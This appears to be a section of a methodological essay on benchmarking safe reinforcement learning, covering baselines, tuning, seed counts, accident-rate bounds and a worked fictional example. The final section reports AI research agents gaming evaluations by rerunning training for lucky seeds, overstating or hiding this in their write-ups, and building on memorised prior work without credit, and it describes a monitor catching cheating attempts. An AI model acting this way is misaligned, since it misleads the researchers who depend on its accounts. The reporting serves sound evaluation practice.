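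The scoring rule can affect results more than the method does. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR's standard rule gives the 11-hour figure, though METR was wary of all three. A team that chose its scoring rule after seeing the results could have reported any of these figures.

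### Five baselines

A safe RL paper needs at least these baselines, each of which guards against a different mistake:

- **Do nothing.** This gives the cost of not trying. Without it, a parked robot can pass for a safe one.
- **Random actions.** These show how much return and cost come with no skill at all.
- **No safety method.** If plain PPO already stays within the limit, as it did on the easiest walking task in CRAX, the task can't test a safety method.
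- **Fixed penalties.** A sweep over weights gives a rough Pareto frontier, and shows whether adjusting the penalty during training achieves anything.
- **A tuned Lagrangian method.** This is what a competent engineer would probably use already, so it is the method to beat.

A paper that claims a particular ability, such as memory or teamwork, also needs a policy without it, like the open-loop StarCraft agents.

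None of these baselines shows how much room for improvement is left. Patterson and colleagues suggest adding an oracle, which has information or computing power that the learner lacks. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, build the whole task backwards from its solution. A small example shows how this works. Suppose a controller should bring an error s to zero, and the designer wants the best action to be a = −s and the lowest possible total cost to be s². A system that fits is

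> ds/dt = −½s + a, with a cost of 2s² + a² per unit of time

For any action, the cost per unit of time plus the rate of change of s² equals (s + a)². This is never negative and is zero only when a = −s, so no controller that brings the error to zero can have a total cost below the starting value of s². From s = 1, doing nothing has a total cost of 2 and the optimum has a total cost of 1. A learner that reaches 1.1 has therefore closed 90% of the gap between them, regardless of how other learners scored. Such tasks are artificial, and in this basic form they have one cost to minimise instead of a return to maximise under a separate limit, so they can only supplement a safety benchmark.

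### Equal tuning on separate tasks

Each method should be tuned over the same number of configurations, and the paper should state that number. If the baseline has one hyperparameter and the new method has two, Patterson and colleagues would try, for example, six values for the baseline and a three-by-two grid for the new method. The new method then gets a coarser search of each hyperparameter, which seems fair because it has more of them. The search also has to include general hyperparameters such as PPO's clipping parameter. If the best value lies at the end of the range, the range was too narrow.

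Default settings are no substitute for this search. Patterson and colleagues compared a simple deep Q-learning agent with a freely available version of DQN on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. DQN looked much worse with settings tuned for another task, but improved greatly once they retuned it.

The winning settings then need to be rerun with new seeds, because their tuning scores are too high. But if the tuning runs were noisy, a researcher may pick a mediocre setting and then measure its score very precisely. Patterson and colleagues propose running every setting about ten times, then resampling those runs many times and picking the best setting each time. The spread of the results then includes the uncertainty about which setting is best. Because each resample still picks a maximum, the average result is too high, so I would use this method to measure spread rather than to produce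 the headline score.

Tuning and testing also need separate tasks, or the method may only fit the tasks it is tested on. On Atari, a common suggestion is to tune on five games and test on the other 52. On a safety benchmark, researchers could tune on some layouts and robots and test on others, although Patterson and colleagues note that nobody knows much about how to choose good tuning tasks.

### Enough runs, and the worst of them

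The seed-count formula from the Atari cases gives the number of runs needed to detect the smallest gain that matters. Patterson and colleagues recommend reducing that number by pairing runs, so that both methods start from the same random layouts and the analysis uses the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so 63 seeds per method become 32 when ρ is 0.5. Pairing may help less in deep RL, because DER's scores were barely correlated even between two sets of runs with identical seeds.

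Averages also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of runs fail badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these failures is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. On another task, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and the interquartile mean would exclude those agents.

A safety paper should therefore report the share of training runs that exceed the cost limit and the cost of the worst run, along with the average. It should do this at several limits, because the plain rule and the PID rule swapped ranks when the limit changed. Patterson and colleagues also suggest tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a chosen share of runs, such as 90%.

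### What a clean record proves

Sometimes a test produces no accidents at all. Suppose the chance of an accident is p per episode and the episodes are independent. The chance of n clean episodes is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

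> p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 episodes without an accident give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the accident rate. A robot with an accident rate of 1% would still get through 300 episodes without an accident 5% of the time, and a robot with a rate of 0.5% would do so 22% of the time. So 300 clean episodes barely rule out a rate of 1% and don't rule out lower rates. A robot that passed this test could still have several accidents a day if it ran 1,000 episodes daily. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean episodes.

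With one accident in 300 episodes, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the figure for any number of accidents.

If all 300 episodes come from one trained policy, the bound applies to that policy and not to the training method, which might produce a dangerous policy on the next seed. For a claim about the method, n is the number of training runs, and if ten out of ten runs are safe, the upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is 26%. The episodes also have to differ, because running a deterministic policy 300 times on the same layout amounts to one test.

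### Taking the method apart

When a method has three new parts, one of them may produce the whole gain. Researchers can find out which by removing the parts one at a time, as long as they retune after each removal. Patterson and colleagues point out that the original settings suited the complete method, so a version with a part missing may do badly only because its settings are now wrong. When a part supplies information, replacing it with a random signal is a good control, as with the random rewards for language models.

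The gain may also come from better general ability. For a robot, researchers can remove the hazards and check whether the new method drives better. For a language model, they can report ordinary capability tests next to the safety scores and compare models of similar capability.

### A fictional method goes through the protocol

Suppose a team invents Foresight, a method for warehouse robots that adds two parts to PPO-Lagrangian. One is a network that predicts collisions and raises the penalty when one looks likely. The other averages the measured cost over ten batches before using it to update the multiplier. In a first test with five seeds and a cost limit of 25, Foresight gets a return of 20.0 at a cost of 24, and PPO-Lagrangian with default settings gets 16.0 at a cost of 27. In the draft abstract, the team claims 25% more return within the cost limit.

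The team then starts again. It decides that a gain of 2 points of return would matter, and that it will also compare the share of unsafe runs. It sets limits of 10, 25 and 50. Each method that needs training gets 30 settings with three runs each on two practice maps, and the team keeps the setting with the highest return within the limit. Twenty pilot runs of PPO-Lagrangian give a standard deviation of 3 points, so the formula asks for 2 × 2.8² × (3/2)² ≈ 36 seeds per method. The team uses 40, on a third map. At a limit of 25, it gets these results:

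| Method | Return | Average cost | Runs over the limit | Worst run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Random actions | 0.6 | 34 | – | – |
| PPO, no penalty | 27.0 | 71 | 40 of 40 | 93 |
| Best fixed penalty | 17.9 | 23.0 | 16 of 40 | 40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19.4 | 22.8 | 14 of 40 | 36 |
| Foresight | 19.9 | 22.5 | 5 of 40 | 28 |

In the first three rows, a robot that stays still or drives at random earns little reward, and one that ignores cost goes far over the limit, so the map is a real test.

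Tuning PPO-Lagrangian cut Foresight's lead in return from 4.0 points to 0.5. The standard error of that lead is 3 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.67, so the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.8. The whole interval lies within ±2 points, the smallest difference the team said would matter, so the methods tie on return.

The share of unsafe runs fell from 35% to 12.5%. The 95% interval for this reduction is wide, from 4.5 to 40.5 percentage points, but it excludes zero. A table of average costs would have hidden the improvement, because the averages differ by only 0.3. Foresight reduces the number of unsafe runs from 17 to 6 at a limit of 10, but only from 9 to 8 at a limit of 50, so it seems to help only when the limit is fairly strict. With the hazards removed, both methods earn about the same return, which suggests that Foresight's safety improvement doesn't come just from better driving.

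Next, the team removes each part separately and retunes. Of 40 runs, 13 are unsafe without the averaging and 6 are unsafe without the collision predictor. The averaging seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe runs, though 40 runs may be too few to detect a modest contribution from the predictor. Because the team chose the version without the predictor after seeing these results, it trains that version on 40 new seeds, and 5 of those runs are unsafe.

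In the new abstract, the team reports that averaging the cost over ten batches made unsafe runs less common at strict limits, with no measurable change in return. This claim is smaller than the first, but an engineer could rely on it. If the team then picks one policy and runs 600 new episodes without hitting a person, it can add that this policy's collision rate on that map is probably below 0.5%.

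### Is benchmarking worth the cost?

The example requires 1,160 training runs. These would take eight or nine days on one GPU at the speed of CRAX, or about seven months on a simulator 25 times slower.

Jordan and colleagues warn that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation. To support this, they ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks and treated the resulting averages as the true values. They then drew smaller samples to see how often bootstrap intervals missed those values. They concluded that researchers shouldn't trust these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds under a strict scoring rule, which sets the task weights so that no algorithm can come first just because the weights favour it.

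Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that ten runs per game were about enough, but the two studies measured different things. The interquartile mean over 26 games leaves out the extreme scores, whereas Jordan and colleagues kept them because they wanted to reward algorithms that work reliably. Jordan and colleagues also corrected for comparing many algorithms at once, which makes the interval depend on the far tails of the bootstrap, and a small sample estimates those poorly. Their figure is a fair warning to anyone ranking eight algorithms, but it is probably too pessimistic for one planned comparison between two methods.

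Their other objection is that a benchmark can show which algorithm did best but not why. They surveyed 144 empirical papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found benchmarking in 91% and experiments on how an algorithm works in only 35%. They want more of these experiments, which they call scientific testing. In their example, agents explore a small grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 placed ten steps away and a reward of 10 placed seventeen steps away. They measured how far each agent's value estimates were from the best possible ones in every part of the grid, rather than comparing only returns. Agents that sometimes restarted in rarely visited places learned better behaviour across the whole grid, but none came close to the optimum. They would then use benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside such a controlled setting.

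This is good advice for understanding a method, and removing parts in the Foresight example is a test of this kind. But it can't replace counting violations when the claim is about safety. Someone deciding whether a robot may work near people needs to know how often it goes over the limit, even if the reason is well understood.

Researchers can also share baseline runs, and *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) collects tracked training runs so that each team doesn't have to produce its own. Patterson and colleagues would accept borrowed results only if the code is trustworthy, the scores show the baseline at its best, and little else differs in the comparison. A sequential test such as AdaStop reduces the number of runs needed when the difference between algorithms is large. If a lab still can't do enough runs, Patterson and colleagues recommend that it choose a different question that it can answer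 properly with its resources.

### Will the simple method still work at a larger scale?

Some of the cases support the argument that a complex method's advantage will appear only with bigger models, more data or harder tasks. Giving the value estimate the full state made no difference in two-player Hanabi but helped with five players, and adjustable penalties that worked on simple robots often left the four-legged robot almost motionless. Rainbow clearly beat DQN after 50 million steps, while the plain dueling network beat several newer methods after 100,000 steps.

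The remedy is to test the method and the baseline at more than one scale and report how the gap between them changes. If a method gains 1 point over the baseline with a small network, 3 with a medium one and 6 with a large one, its complexity is probably worthwhile, even if the small-network result alone looked like a tie. The baseline needs retuning at each size, since settings that suit a small network may not suit a large one. Without results at several sizes, any claim about whether the simple method will keep up at larger ones is only a prediction.

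Patterson and colleagues also warn reviewers against rejecting an idea because it doesn't beat the best score on a popular benchmark. A new method has usually been refined less than its rivals, and a clear account of one setting where it helps can be more useful than another small benchmark gain. Researchers can still explore such methods under a strict protocol, since it limits only what they may claim.

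### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now invent and test training methods themselves. They can try hundreds of variants in a few days, which greatly worsens the old problem of reporting the variant that scored best by chance.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing baseline. The held-out discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people recently developed in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO, and the agents had no internet access to look it up.

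Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training down, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Yet both write-ups implied success and made existing ideas look new. Both models had rerun nearly identical training and benefited from the random variation. This is seed selection, the same fault that Patterson and colleagues imitated on Half-Cheetah, and computing the final score on new seeds would expose it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out.

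A discovery can't serve as a held-out test once it is in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored highest, but it had apparently memorised details of SDPO and built on a partial copy of it without mentioning this.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got more encouraging results on a different problem. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents' score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, it used the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

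> share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

Chen and colleagues also had a hidden benchmark for each failure, which the agents were never told about. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used each hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for further study, so it was no longer an independent test of that choice. For an independent test, they used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models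 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A capability check rejected any method that clearly reduced scores in knowledge, maths or following instructions, but it could miss small losses and losses in other skills.

This design is much better than most of those in the table. Its weakest part is the comparison with people. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150. Luck therefore inflates the agents' score more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The geometric mean also penalized the human ideas harshly, since an idea that helped on all but one benchmark scored zero.

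A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cases.

The agents also made their methods more complex over time, as human researchers often do. More complex methods scored higher overall, but later methods had the benefit of what the agents had already learned. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

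In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimized directly for the Petri score, so Petri was no longer a held-out test, and the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

The two studies' results may differ less than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. Epoch AI's agents had to improve on a strong existing method, while the methods in the alignment study mostly had to improve on an untreated model. A harder test would compare those methods with the best published remedy for each failure, tuned with the same budget. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, so it would now be cheap to have another agent spend the same 48 hours tuning the baseline.
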